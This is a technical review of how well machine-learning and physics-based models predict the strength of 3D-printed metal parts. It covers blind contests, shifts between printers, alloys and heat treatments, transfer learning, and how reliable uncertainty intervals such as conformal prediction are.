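In a blind contest, the organisers test the specimens but keep the results secret until the teams have submitted their predictions, so the teams can't tune their models to the answers, even by accident. Three US organisations have run such contests on printed metal.

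The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and America Makes launched four challenges on the nickel alloy Inconel 625 in November 2019, with $235,000 in prizes, according to *America Makes, AFRL Announce Winners of 3D Model Prediction Challenge Series*. Sixteen teams submitted 20 responses. Two challenges asked teams to predict structure from process data, and two asked them to predict properties from structure. Each pair had one challenge at the scale of a whole part and one at the scale of the microstructure. AFRL and America Makes' *CHALLENGE RESULTS ANNOUNCED* (2020) names a division of the software company Dassault Systèmes as the top performer in predicting the strain locked into a part. A group at Northwestern University did best at predicting the shape and microstructure of single laser tracks. Because the challenges tested the step from process to structure separately from the step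 from structure to properties, they did not show how well anyone could predict a property directly from process records.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, issued its third fracture challenge in 2016. *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* describes the test piece, a printed 316L steel bar with holes and internal cavities that no conventional machine tool could have cut. The teams received extensive tensile test results for plain and notched specimens, and had to predict how the bar would deform and break. In *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*, Karlson, Alleman and colleagues (2019) describe how one team fitted a physical model to these results. In the model, the steel's resistance depends on the direction and speed of loading. The team then used statistics to allow for uncertainty in the material and the shape. The contest was a hard test of prediction for a new shape,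 but the teams did not have to predict the steel's strength from how it was printed.

NIST's AM Bench comes closer to testing predictions of properties. The 2022 round drew 138 entries from 19 groups across all its problems, according to NIST's *AM Bench 2022 Challenge Submissions and Awards*. For one problem, NIST cut 96 tensile specimens at various angles from blocks of Inconel 625. In some blocks the laser had scanned back and forth along one axis, and in others the scan direction had turned by 90° after each layer. Five teams received maps of the grains and the stress–strain results for one angle and one scan pattern, and had to predict the remaining results. Moser, Benzing and colleagues (2024) report the outcome in *AM Bench 2022 Macroscale Tensile Challenge at Different Orientations*.

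Most of the teams used crystal plasticity, which simulates how each grain deforms as its planes of atoms slip. One team did very well with a more "semi-empirical" approach, which generally means fitting simple physical formulas to measurements. No team did well on every prediction, and all had trouble with the blocks scanned in one direction, for which they had no tensile results. This is a small example of distribution shift affecting physics-based models even though their equations are correct.

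A second 2022 problem used a single specimen about 0.2 mm thick and 0.2 mm wide. Six groups received detailed maps of its grains and pores. They consistently overpredicted its stiffness and its strain at maximum stress. Properties related to fracture were especially hard to predict, even though the groups knew where the pores were.

The 2025 round had 86 entries from 24 groups. In the tensile problem, teams had to predict the average properties of eight specimens from process and microstructure data. NIST's *AM Bench AMB2025-02 Measurements and Challenge Problems* specifies that they would receive no mechanical property data. This task is much closer to what manufacturers hope process-property models can do. Five teams entered. NIST's *AM Bench 2025 Challenge Submissions and Awards* lists 25 awards, none for this problem. Six of the other 18 problems also had no award, so the lack of one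 here is only weak evidence that the predictions were poor.

The fatigue problem used about 50 specimens of Ti-6Al-4V. Technicians heated half under high pressure and gave the other half the same heat treatment in a vacuum. Teams received the fatigue results for the pressed specimens, along with pore scans and grain maps for both halves (Benzing, Moser and colleagues, 2025, *NIST AM Benchmarks 2025*). They had to predict the stress–life curve of the vacuum-treated specimens, and the fatigue strength and crack starting point of particular specimens. Pressing closes pores but vacuum treatment does not, so the teams probably had to predict failures from larger pores than those in the specimens whose lives they knew.

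Each part of the fatigue problem drew six entries. Teams from the National University of Singapore and Auburn University shared first place for predicting the stress–life curve, and Auburn also won for predicting the strengths of particular specimens. The problem was blind and tested a change in heat treatment. However, all the specimens came from one build, as NIST had announced beforehand, so the results could not show how the models would perform on another.

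Winning a small contest also involves luck. Suppose six teams have equally good models, each with a typical error of 25 MPa, and must predict one average strength. If their errors are independent, the best prediction has an even chance of being within 3.5 MPa of the actual strength. The spread of all the entries is a better guide to how far a manufacturer could trust such a model than the winner's error is.

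The contests provide little evidence on whether neural networks predict better than physics-based models. The success of the semi-empirical entry in the 2022 tensile problem shows that simulating every grain in detail is not always necessary, but a semi-empirical method is very different from a network trained on process records. NIST's list of the 2025 winners does not give their methods. The contests also suit physics-based models because teams receive detailed measurements of the metal but few mechanical test results, which would leave a network trained from scratch with little to learn from. A fairer test for process-property models would give teams sensor records and test results from perhaps 20 builds, then have them predict the strengths of coupons from several more, including some from a printer new to the teams.

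## What happens when the machine, powder, shape or alloy changes?

A process-property model can go wrong in three ways when production changes. Its inputs can move outside the range of the training data, an unrecorded factor that affects the property can change while the inputs stay the same, or the sensor that supplies the inputs can drift.

Out-of-range inputs are the easiest to recognise. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a tool that predicts melt pool size in 316L steel from laser power and speed. It uses fourth-order polynomials fitted to 279 simulated tracks, at 160 to 430 W and 100 to 1,500 mm/s. A term in the fourth power of speed is more than three times as large at 2,000 mm/s as at 1,500 mm/s, so a polynomial that fits well inside the range can give absurd answers beyond it. The tool therefore replaces any out-of-range setting with the nearest permitted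 one and flags the change. These limits don't catch new combinations of settings that are each within range.

A part's properties can change even when the model's inputs stay the same. In *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Ti-6Al-4V* (Schur, 2023), one furnace kept printed titanium above 705 °C for 4.6 hours and another for 2.3 hours. The longer treatment made the metal weaker and more ductile. A model that used only laser settings and camera images would have predicted the same strength for both. Statisticians call a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome "concept shift", and a change in the inputs themselves "covariate shift". Checking the inputs can reveal covariate shift, but detecting concept shift requires new strength tests or a record of the missing cause.

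Sensor drift changes the recorded data but not the metal. Suppose metal vapour slowly coats the window in front of a photodiode, which then registers 5% less light. The readings now look like those of a cooler melt pool, so the model may predict weaker steel. Recalibrating the sensor fixes this, because the link between true temperature and strength still holds. A change of instrument can also alter the data when the metal is the same. Paul, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of IN718 Parts on Similar L-PBF Systems*, measured an average grain size of 22.5 micrometres in metal from one printer and 37.8 in metal from two others. They used electron diffraction for the first printer and a light microscope for the others, and they attribute the gap mainly to this difference in method.

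### Six printers of the same model

Schur's study is a rare test of how much identical printers differ. Six organisations each printed the same six builds of Ti-6Al-4V on an EOS M290, a common laser powder bed fusion printer, using one lot of powder and the same settings. Strength was very consistent. Within each printer's output, its standard deviation was 1.0 to 2.4% of the average, compared with 1.8% for conventionally made titanium that Schur also tested. Among the four organisations that used the same furnace, average ultimate strength ranged only from 1,139 to 1,174 MPa.

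Heat treatment caused the largest differences. The two organisations that used their own furnaces produced weaker and more ductile metal than the other four. One of these furnaces kept the metal above 705 °C for longer than the shared furnace did, which let the grains coarsen and explains the result. The other kept it above 705 °C for almost exactly as long as the shared furnace, but cooled it faster below 500 °C. The study's rules allowed this because nobody expected the microstructure to change much at such temperatures. Schur could not establish whether the faster cooling or the printer caused the second organisation's result.

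The furnace also produced a misleading trend at one organisation, where strength rose by 5 or 6 MPa with each of the first five builds. The rise looked like an effect of reusing the powder, but the organisation had heat-treated builds 1 to 3 in one batch and builds 4 and 5 in another, and the first batch spent ten minutes longer in the annealing range. A model with the build number as an input could have fitted a nonexistent powder effect and extrapolated it to build 20.

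One printer had a problem that average strength did not reveal. Its coupons contained an average of 59 pores wider than 0.125 mm, more than any coupon from the other five printers. The pores lay in lines that turned by about 67° from one layer to the next, as the laser pattern did. A damaged powder-spreading blade would have left lines in only one direction, so Schur suspects the optics, the laser, the gas flow or the software. This printer had the most laser hours, 3,987, but another with 3,838 hours had no such problem. One coupon from the affected printer stretched only 6.3% before breaking and had large unmelted gaps across its fracture surface. Such pores would probably matter much more in fatigue, which Schur left to a later phase.

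On another printer, strength fell during the study, possibly because the width of the laser spot had changed. A spot that becomes 10% wider spreads the laser's power over 21% more area, which lowers the intensity by 17% without changing the recorded power or speed. Settings close to a threshold are especially sensitive to such changes. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani found that the settings with the least spatter often gave a melt pool barely deep enough to fuse the powder layer. With an assumed random variation of 2% in power and speed, these settings had about a 6% chance of falling into a faulty regime, compared with almost none for settings chosen with a safety margin.

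Paul and colleagues compared three more M290s, using Inconel 718, and found average strengths that differed by about 20 MPa. They cannot say how much of this came from the printers, because one printer's metal was made from reused powder from a different supplier and heat-treated at a different site. Cheaper machines may vary more from the start. *A Collaborative Process Parameter Recommender System for Fleets of Networked Manufacturing Machines* (2025) describes ten printers, each assembled by a different person, and attributes differences in print quality partly to alignment, tension and wear, which alter how each machine vibrates.

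### Changes within one factory

A coupon's position on the build plate can affect its properties, even on one printer. Argon flows across the plate to carry away smoke, which can block part of the laser's light where the flow is weak. The beam also strikes the outer parts of the plate at a slant, which stretches the spot into an ellipse. Most of the printers in Schur's study showed negligible variation across the plate. In the others, pores were least harmful near the centre, but the harm varied along the gas flow in some printers and outwards in all directions in another. A model fitted to one printer's pattern may therefore apply the wrong correction to the next.

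Reused powder can pick up oxygen and lose its finest particles. Over six builds, Schur found no trend in porosity or tensile properties that reuse could explain. At one participating organisation, the powder's oxygen content rose by 0.0007 percentage points per build. At that rate, it would reach the permitted limit after about 71 builds. However, the participating organisations replaced up to 13% of the powder with fresh material after each build, which diluted any aged powder. Changing to a new powder lot may affect properties more than moderate reuse does, since Tay found that lots with more oxygen produced stronger titanium.

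A part's shape affects its properties through heat, because the metal cools less between passes when a layer is small. If the metal beneath the laser is at 300 °C instead of 100 °C, a steel that melts at about 1,400 °C has to warm by only 1,100 °C instead of 1,300 °C, which has roughly the same effect as raising the laser power by 18%. This change doesn't show up in the inputs of a model that uses only machine settings, but if a model uses temperature records, it may appear as an out-of-range input, which engineers can at least notice.

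Software determines the path of the laser, the order of the tracks and the treatment of edges. An update can change these without changing the power and speed shown on the operator's screen. There is little direct evidence that such changes affect strength. The printer that made porous parts in Schur's study ran an older generation of software than the other five, but that is only one of several possible causes. Glaessgen and colleagues hope that simulation will, among other benefits, speed up requalification after minor hardware or software changes.

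Changing the alloy can reverse the effect of a setting. Vendrell-Gallart, Negarandeh and colleagues (2025), in *A preliminary data fusion study to assess the feasibility of Foundation Process-Property Models*, compared 316L with 17-4 PH, a stainless steel strengthened by tiny particles. They printed small cubes of 316L at the same 270 combinations of settings earlier researchers had used for 17-4 PH. The rank correlation between the two steels' hardness was −0.58, so settings that made one steel harder tended to make the other softer. More laser power hardened 17-4 PH but slightly softened 316L.

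### From coupon to bracket

A prediction can fail even when the printer, powder and alloy stay the same, because the model was trained on coupons and the manufacturer needs to know about a part. A part cools differently from a coupon and often has surfaces that no tool can reach. *Correlating the fatigue strength with surface finish imperfections in LPBF Ti-6Al-4V alloys* compares titanium specimens left rough after printing with others that were machined, etched or tumbled. All had a yield strength of about 900 MPa, but the rough ones stretched only 10% before breaking, compared with 18% for the machined ones. The stress amplitude that specimens could bear for ten million cycles ranged from 200 to 500 MPa, depending on the size of their flaws. A model trained on machined coupons could therefore predict a rough part's yield strength correctly but be badly wrong about its fatigue strength.

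How far the metal stretches before breaking also depends on build direction and part size. Schur's horizontal coupons stretched 18 to 30% less than upright ones from the same printers, and the arms of a bracket may point in any direction. *Ductile fracture model describing the impact of internal pores* reports that a larger titanium specimen breaks at a smaller strain than a small one when a pore takes up the same share of each cross-section. Small coupons can therefore make porous metal seem more ductile than it would be in a large part.

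In 2026 a Penn State team tested whether a model built on coupon data could predict the failure of a complicated part (Lucas, 2026, *Model built on lab tests predicts how complex 3D-printed metal parts will fail*). The parts were titanium brackets made of dozens of connected struts, some with deliberately placed pores of known size. The team confirmed the pore sizes with X-ray scans, then pulled the brackets until they broke. The model predicted the load each bracket could carry across a wide range of pore sizes and positions, and identified where nearly all of them would break.

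The model is physics-based, not a neural network. Its equations describe fracture, and tests on coupons supply the constants. It combines the size of a pore with the stress state, meaning the mixture of pulling, bending and shearing around it. Models that used only one of the two overestimated the strength of the brackets. A related model for steel uses the Mohr–Coulomb rule, in which metal breaks when the stresses on some plane through it satisfy

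τ + c₁σₙ = c₂

where τ is the shear stress along the plane, σₙ is the stress pulling it apart, and c₁ and c₂ are constants fitted to tests. A pore-size-dependent version lowers the limit as the pores grow. Engineers first break coupons with different pores under different kinds of load to find the constants. They then simulate the stresses throughout the part and look for the lowest load at which any point reaches its limit.

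The team also simulated more than 1,000 brackets with the random pores typical of printed metal. These pores had almost no effect on simple coupons, but in the brackets they lowered the expected strength and made it less consistent. Allison Beese, who led the work, told Lucas that "coupon tests alone can make a material look more forgiving than it is".

Part of the reason is that a bracket has more places to fail. If a strut has a 1% chance of containing a harmful pore at a highly stressed point, a bracket with 40 such struts has a 33% chance of containing at least one. The struts also bend and shear as the bracket deforms, whereas a tensile coupon is mostly pulled. Pores would be unacceptable in only a small fraction of the bracket's volume, so inspectors could concentrate on those regions and set a different pore size limit for each.

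The bracket results are good evidence that a model can carry over from coupons to parts when the material stays the same. But the team knew the location and size of the pores, whereas a model that starts from process records would have to predict those too. The team also broke the brackets with a single pull, so the results provide little evidence about fatigue.

### Transfer learning

When production changes, a manufacturer would like to adapt an existing model instead of starting again. Transfer learning begins with a model trained on plentiful source data and adapts it using a little target data from the new conditions. In the usual method, fine-tuning, developers copy the trained weights and continue training on the new coupons:

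w₀ = w_source, then w ← w − η ∂L_target/∂w

Engineers may update the network's weights in small steps, or freeze its early layers, to preserve more of what it learned from the source data. *Comparison of Transfer Learning based Additive Manufacturing Models via A Case Study* (2023) lists attempts to transfer models between printers, from stainless steel to bronze, and from laser powder bed fusion to binder jetting.

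Transfer can improve predictions moderately. In *Accurate Inverse Process Optimization Framework in Laser Directed Energy Deposition* (2024), researchers adapted a model of melt-pool shape to pure nickel using 56 laser tracks. Its R² for melt-pool area was 0.902, compared with 0.827 for a model trained without transfer. If both were tested on the same tracks, the adapted model's squared error was 43% lower. Fine-tuning can also improve one output and not another. In *Learning and Adaptation in Wire Arc Additive Manufacturing Bead Geometry Control* (2026), researchers updated a model of welded layers using data from the layer just finished. Its height predictions improved significantly, but its width predictions became slightly worse on some layers.

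In *A Dynamic Time Warping-Transfer Learning Approach to Transferring Knowledge in Stress-strain Behaviors*, Duan and Wu (2025) were more ambitious and tried to predict the stress–strain curves of three printed metals from tests on plastic coupons, which are much cheaper to print and break. They had 25 coupons of each of four plastics: nylon, PLA, a carbon-fibre plastic and a resin.

They first scaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so that only its shape mattered. A method called dynamic time warping then stretched or compressed each plastic's curves along the strain axis to match the metal's, and measured the remaining difference. Duan and Wu trained a network on the closest plastic and fine-tuned it on just two metal coupons. Resin was the closest match for aluminium and titanium, and nylon for carbon steel. The average errors over the whole curve were:

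| Metal | Two metal coupons, no transfer | All four plastics | Closest plastic | Least similar plastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, tracks 0.10 mm apart | 13.3% | 9.0% | 7.0% | 42.1% |
| Aluminium, tracks 0.15 mm apart | 35.5% | 25.0% | 17.1% | 35.8% |
| Titanium, flat coupons | 14.3% | 18.2% | 12.0% | 54.8% |
| Titanium, round coupons | 22.8% | 30.2% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Carbon steel | 26.3% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 43.7% |

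The most similar plastic always helped, and the least similar one always made predictions worse, an effect known as negative transfer. The network starts with a pattern that is wrong for the metal, and two coupons are too few to correct it. In all five datasets, the measured similarity ranked the four plastics in the same order as the errors. This is encouraging, but the datasets cover only three metals.

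Transfer from all four plastics made the predictions worse for titanium but better for the other metals. Duan and Wu report that it gave a higher average error than no transfer, 22.9% against 20.5%. Those averages appear to count every point on every curve equally, which gives titanium about 70% of the weight. If each dataset counts equally, transfer from all four plastics gives a slightly lower average error than no transfer, 20.7% against 22.4%.

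The network probably carried over the general shape of a stress-strain curve, which rises steeply and then bends. It could not have learned from the plastics how laser power affects titanium, because the two process inputs during training on resin were ultraviolet exposure and post-processing time. Laser power and speed replaced them during fine-tuning. Because strain is an input, the network predicts the stress at a given stretch but not the stretch at which the coupon breaks, which is important to know for a critical part.

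Adding data from an alloy that seems similar can also make predictions worse. Vendrell-Gallart and colleagues combined their two steels, 316L and 17-4 PH, in one model, with the alloy as an extra input. They used Gaussian processes, which predict a value from nearby training points and learn how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. In a model that predicted only porosity, adding 316L data raised the error for 17-4 PH slightly, from 2.18 to 2.38 percentage points, while adding 17-4 PH data lowered the error for 316L from 2.15 to 1.84. In a model that predicted porosity and hardness together, the porosity error for 17-4 PH rose from 2.35 to 6.14 points. Some of that increase may come from the rigid structure of the joint model. But the fitted models also treated the two steels as almost independent, so data from one could do little to improve predictions for the other.

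There is no general rule for how much new data transfer requires. Duan and Wu used two coupons, and the nickel study used 56 tracks. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani found that 40 to 50 well-spread simulations were enough to reproduce their map of faulty settings, and they suggest this number as a guide for a new alloy or machine. These are amounts of data for fitting a model. Two coupons can shift a predicted curve towards the right level, but they show almost nothing about how much strength varies between builds.

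### Domain adaptation

Sensor records from a new printer are cheap, while broken coupons are expensive. Domain adaptation tries to use the records alone. One common method divides the network into two parts. The first condenses each sensor record into a short list of features z, and the second predicts strength from z. Developers train both parts on the old printer's coupons, but add a penalty that grows when the features from the two printers differ:

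L = L_source + λ × MMD²

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures the difference between two collections of data. With a function k that is near 1 for similar records and near 0 for dissimilar ones,

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two collections are alike, the three terms cancel. Training then favours features that look the same on both printers, and the second part of the network can use what it learned from the old coupons.

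This works well when the new printer's camera takes slightly brighter pictures, because the network can learn to ignore brightness. It can be dangerous if the new printer produces more pores. The penalty then encourages the network to ignore signs of those pores, because they distinguish the two printers. The method also cannot correct for a different furnace, which changes the strength without changing the sensor records. Without any strength tests from the new printer, developers cannot tell these situations apart.

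MMD is also useful simply as a measure of distance. *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026) reports that the errors of specialised networks rose consistently as new microstructures became less like the training data. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a set of public tests for domain adaptation, offers easy, medium and hard shifts in simulated engineering problems such as electric motor design. Its developers warn that the size of a change in an input setting can be a poor guide to how difficult the shift is for a model. The tests are simulated, so they omit the unrecorded differences between real printers.

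### Do physics-informed models extrapolate safely?

Physics-informed models might seem to avoid these problems, because heat flows by the same law in every printer:

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + Q

Here T is temperature, ρ is density, c is heat capacity, k is thermal conductivity and Q is the heat supplied by the laser. The equation expresses conservation of energy, which holds for any machine, shape or alloy, but the values in it don't carry over. Density, heat capacity and conductivity depend on the alloy. Q depends on the width of the laser spot and the share of the light that the metal absorbs. Engineers usually have to fit that share to measurements, and setting it 10% too low has the same effect as entering a laser power that is 10% too low.

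Experiments with temperature models are consistent with this. *PiGRAND* (2026), a physics-informed network, was trained on printed stainless steel and then applied directly to steel parts of other sizes, but it was adapted to a nickel alloy by transfer learning. A new setting can be enough to require retraining. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Regulated by Finite Element Analysis for Simulation Acceleration* (2025) moved a network from 100 W and 800 mm/s to 60 W and 600 mm/s. The equations stayed the same, but the network had to be retrained because its weights described the solution for one setting only. Retraining took about 11 minutes, compared with 95 minutes from scratch.

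A network's predictions can violate physical law when the shape changes. *Federated Physics-Informed Thermal Field Prediction Across Unseen Geometries in Distributed Additive Manufacturing* (2026) compares networks trained at one site with a network trained jointly by several sites, using 50 new shapes per site in each test. Across four scenarios, the single-site networks became less accurate and violated the heat equation more, while the joint network did neither. Variety in the training examples therefore still matters.

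Thresholds are another weak point. Keyholing occurs in many alloys when the melt pool is too deep for its width, but published values for the critical ratio range from 1.0 to 2.2. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani use 1.25 for 316L, a value from tests on a nickel alloy, and they point out that the true threshold depends on the alloy and the machine. Their tool rejects requests about other alloys, but it doesn't take the machine as an input, so it would give the same answer for a printer with a wider laser spot.

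Sometimes the best form of the equation changes as well. The papers related to the Penn State brackets compare stress-based and strain-based fracture rules. For 316L steel, the strain-based rules worked up to the largest pores in the tests, which took up 16% of the cross-section. For titanium, the stress-based rules worked better, because titanium with a large pore breaks after little permanent stretching. Fitting new constants to the steel's rule would not have removed this difference, and tests on porous titanium were needed to show which rule to use.

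## Can a model tell when its prediction is unreliable?

A change of machine, powder or heat treatment can make a model's predictions badly wrong. Engineers could still use the model safely if its error bars widened whenever its predictions became less reliable. Metallurgists have tried to build such models since the 1990s, starting with steel welds.

### Error bars for weld toughness

Toughness is the energy a metal absorbs as it breaks. The Charpy test measures it by breaking a small notched bar with a sudden blow. Bhadeshia, MacKay and Svensson (1995), in *Impact toughness of C-Mn steel arc welds*, used a neural network to predict Charpy results for welds. Its inputs included the welding process, chemical composition, yield strength, test temperature and microstructure, according to a review by Bhadeshia (1999), *Neural Networks in Materials Science*.

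An ordinary network has one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over many sets, with more probability on those that fit the training data well. MacKay's method finds the best weights, then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from them. A matrix A records the result. The variance of a prediction is then roughly

σ² = σ²_noise + gᵀA⁻¹g

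where g lists how much the prediction changes with each weight. The first term is natural scatter and the second is lack of knowledge. If a weight can change a lot without spoiling the fit, the data say little about its value, and any prediction that depends on it gets a wide error bar. The Materials Algorithms Project, an online library, published the weights, the data for the error bars and the range of every input, so other engineers could reproduce the results.

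The welds in the training data contained at most 821 parts per million of oxygen. When Bhadeshia and colleagues raised the oxygen input above that level and kept the other inputs fixed, the error bars on the model's predictions became much wider. In a review, Bhadeshia calls models whose error bars widen in this way "less dangerous" than models that give only one overall noise level.

An example in Bhadeshia (2006), a later paper also called *Neural Networks in Materials Science*, shows why the error bars should widen. Suppose the measurements are exactly 4, 6 and 8 at inputs of 2, 4 and 6. Both the line y = x + 2 and the curve y = −x³/44 + 3x²/11 + 34/11 fit them perfectly. At an input of 3 the two differ by only 0.07, but at 10 the line gives 12 and the curve gives 7.6. The data can't show which is right, so the gap between their predictions measures the lack of knowledge.

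A prediction with a wide error bar can still be accurate. Bhadeshia's 2006 paper describes a network that predicted the creep rupture strength of steel welds, which is the stress that breaks them after a given time at high temperature. Its predictions were excellent although its error bars were large. Researchers can also use wide error bars to see where new experiments would be most useful. Metzbower, DeLoach and colleagues, some of them at US Navy laboratories, used the same method to predict other weld properties, and describe the error bars as a warning to users where data are sparse or noisy. For a critical part, the error bars must also be wide enough to cover the prediction's actual error.

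### Gaussian processes, ensembles and dropout

In a Gaussian process, a function called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation between two strengths fades as their settings move apart. The variance for a new part is

σ² = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²_noise I)⁻¹k* + σ²_noise

Here k(x, x) is the prediction's variance before the model is given any data, K holds the covariances among the training coupons, and k* holds their covariances with the new part. Suppose strength has an overall standard deviation of 50 MPa, there is one training coupon, and scatter is negligible. If the new part has a correlation of 0.99 with that coupon, the standard deviation of the prediction is 50 × √(1 − 0.99²), or 7 MPa. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 43 MPa. The standard deviation can never exceed 50 MPa, so the interval can still be far too narrow for a part unlike anything in the data.

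The choice of kernel greatly affects the intervals outside the training range. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested this on data from simulated ship turbines. With one kernel, the intervals contained every measurement at speeds above the training range but were twice as wide as the full range of the quantity being predicted. When Lawal and colleagues instead chose the kernel by tuning on the training data, coverage (the share of measurements inside the intervals) fell to 80%. On a dataset about heating buildings, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

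An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. If each network predicts both a strength and the variance around it, the total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted strengths. Suppose five networks predict 1,080, 1,085, 1,090, 1,095 and 1,100 MPa for the foot of the titanium bracket, each with a standard deviation of 30 MPa. These predictions are close together, so the total standard deviation is only 31 MPa. If the networks predict 1,000, 1,045, 1,090, 1,135 and 1,180 MPa for a thin arm, again each with a standard deviation of 30 MPa, the average is still 1,090 MPa but the total standard deviation rises to 70 MPa.

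Dropout can produce varied predictions from one network with less computation than an ensemble. During training, a program switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data. Engineers can leave dropout on afterwards, run the network perhaps 100 times for the same part, and combine the results as they would for an ensemble. Lawal and colleagues note that the resulting prediction intervals are often too narrow in regions where the network had no training data.

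When each model in an ensemble predicts only a strength, the spread of their predictions leaves out natural scatter. Boruah trained 100 gradient-boosting models on random resamples of the steel fatigue data and took the middle 90% of their predictions as an interval. Only 65% of the measured fatigue strengths fell inside it. The models' predictions of the average strength for a given recipe were fairly close together, but individual steels varied around that average.

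Sanpui and colleagues used two kinds of Bayesian network to predict the dimensions of printed plastic parts. The first predicted an average and a variance, which captured only scatter. The second used a distribution over its weights and also captured lack of knowledge, but it was less accurate. Sanpui and colleagues say their Gaussian process captured only scatter, whereas Lawal and colleagues say that Gaussian processes capture both kinds of uncertainty. The formula for a Gaussian process's predicted variance supports Lawal and colleagues, because the variance grows with distance from the training data even when the scatter is constant.

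### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can put an interval around the output of any model, including one that gives no error bar. The engineer holds back some coupons as calibration data, predicts their strengths and records the size of each error.

Suppose there are 99 calibration errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If the error for the next part comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore 90 in 100. If that error is 25 MPa and the model predicts 1,090 MPa, the 90% interval runs from 1,065 to 1,115 MPa. For n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the general rule is to take the error in position

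⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve, and the model does not have to be good. A poor model simply gets a wide interval.

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With 99 errors in each set, the true coverage varies around 90% from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Higher confidence also requires more calibration errors, from at least nine for a 90% interval to at least 9,999 for a 99.99% interval. With fewer, the rank given by the formula is beyond the end of the list of errors.

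The five methods capture different kinds of uncertainty:

| Method | Source of the interval's width | Natural scatter | Lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Correlation with training coupons, plus fitted noise | Yes, usually one level for all parts | Yes, if the kernel is suitable |
| Bayesian neural network | Spread over plausible weights, plus predicted scatter | If the network predicts it | Yes, approximately |
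| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks, plus predicted scatter | If the networks predict it | Only where the networks disagree |
| Dropout | Disagreement between runs, plus predicted scatter | If the network predicts it | Roughly |
| Conformal prediction | Past errors on calibration coupons | Yes, mixed with other errors | Only as far as it affected the calibration coupons |

Conformal prediction depends on exchangeability, which means that the new part could have swapped places with any calibration coupon without changing the statistics. A new machine can break this condition. Suppose the errors on the old machine follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 MPa. The 90% interval is then the prediction plus or minus 24.7 MPa. If a new machine makes every part 30 MPa weaker than the model predicts, the coverage becomes

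Φ((24.7 − 30)/15) − Φ((−24.7 − 30)/15) ≈ 0.36

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The interval looks exactly as it did before, but its coverage has fallen from 90% to 36%. Nearly all the misses are also on the dangerous side. About 64% of parts are now weaker than the bottom of the interval, compared with 5% on the old machine.

Calibration coupons from the new machine would restore the 90% coverage, but the interval would have to widen to about 49 MPa on each side unless the engineer also corrected the bias. More coupons from the old machine would not restore it.

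### How often stated intervals held

A model's uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated when the test conditions match the training conditions. Robertson, Inman and colleagues (2025), in *Microstructure-based Variational Neural Networks for Robust Uncertainty Quantification in Materials Digital Twins*, trained a network to predict how much stiffness varies between materials that have the same two ingredients in different random arrangements. They used 30 simulated microstructures. On held-out data, the predicted distributions matched the simulated ones within the limits expected by chance. They also used the network to predict the variation between printed polymer composite bars. However, they designed the network to capture scatter caused by microstructure, not errors caused by an unfamiliar process.

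Even without a shift, overall coverage can hide poor coverage in one group, as it did for the strongest quarter of Boruah's steels. A Gaussian process's intervals covered only 74% of that group, slightly less than the conformal intervals did. The conformal interval had the same width for every steel, although the errors had a standard deviation of 41 MPa in that quarter and 16 MPa in the rest.

Boruah found two remedies. The first trains a second model to predict the likely size of the error and scales the interval to match. Coverage in the strongest quarter rose from 76% to 87%, and the average width fell from 98 to 95 MPa because the intervals for weaker steels became narrower. The second calibrates each quarter separately, which raised coverage in the strongest quarter to 94%, with an average width of 107 MPa. Part of this improvement came from having only about 22 calibration errors in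 each quarter, because with so few the rule uses a more cautious position in the list.

Coverage can fall much further when the test steels come from a new source. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 90% intervals on tensile strength, predicted from composition and heat treatment. The intervals came from conformalized quantile regression, which predicts the lower and upper limits with separate models, then adjusts both using calibration errors. The main dataset had 1,636 records covering 594 grades of steel.

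| Data held out for testing | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 MPa |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 MPa |
| Whole families, such as duplex stainless steels | 76.1% | 385 MPa |
| Whole sources of data | 37.6% | 412 MPa |

For new sources, the intervals were only 9% wider than for random records, yet they missed 62% of the measured strengths. A similar model's typical error rose from 114 MPa on random records to 277 MPa on new sources, so the intervals widened far too little. Volkov and colleagues caution that the tests differ in several ways and do not isolate one cause. The records also cover many steels, which vary more than parts from a single factory, but a manufacturer that applies a published model to its own steel is also a new source.

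Poor coverage also undermines anything calculated from the interval. SteelAgent can estimate the probability that a steel meets a minimum strength by assuming that its errors follow a bell curve. For one alloy steel it predicted 1,746 MPa, with an interval from 1,546 to 1,945 MPa. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 121 MPa, which gives an 89% chance that the steel exceeds 1,600 MPa. Volkov and colleagues say that such probabilities need checking against real passes and failures before anyone uses them for qualification.

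Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, most of which did not concern manufactured parts. On random splits, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of the measurements in every dataset. In the hardest tests, which used conditions beyond the training range or a new operating regime, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. No method was consistently best, and choosing settings by their performance on training conditions did not help.

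Methods based on decision trees failed most clearly, because their intervals, like their predictions, stay fixed beyond the last training value. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, the tree-based intervals contained only 2 to 4% of the heating loads.

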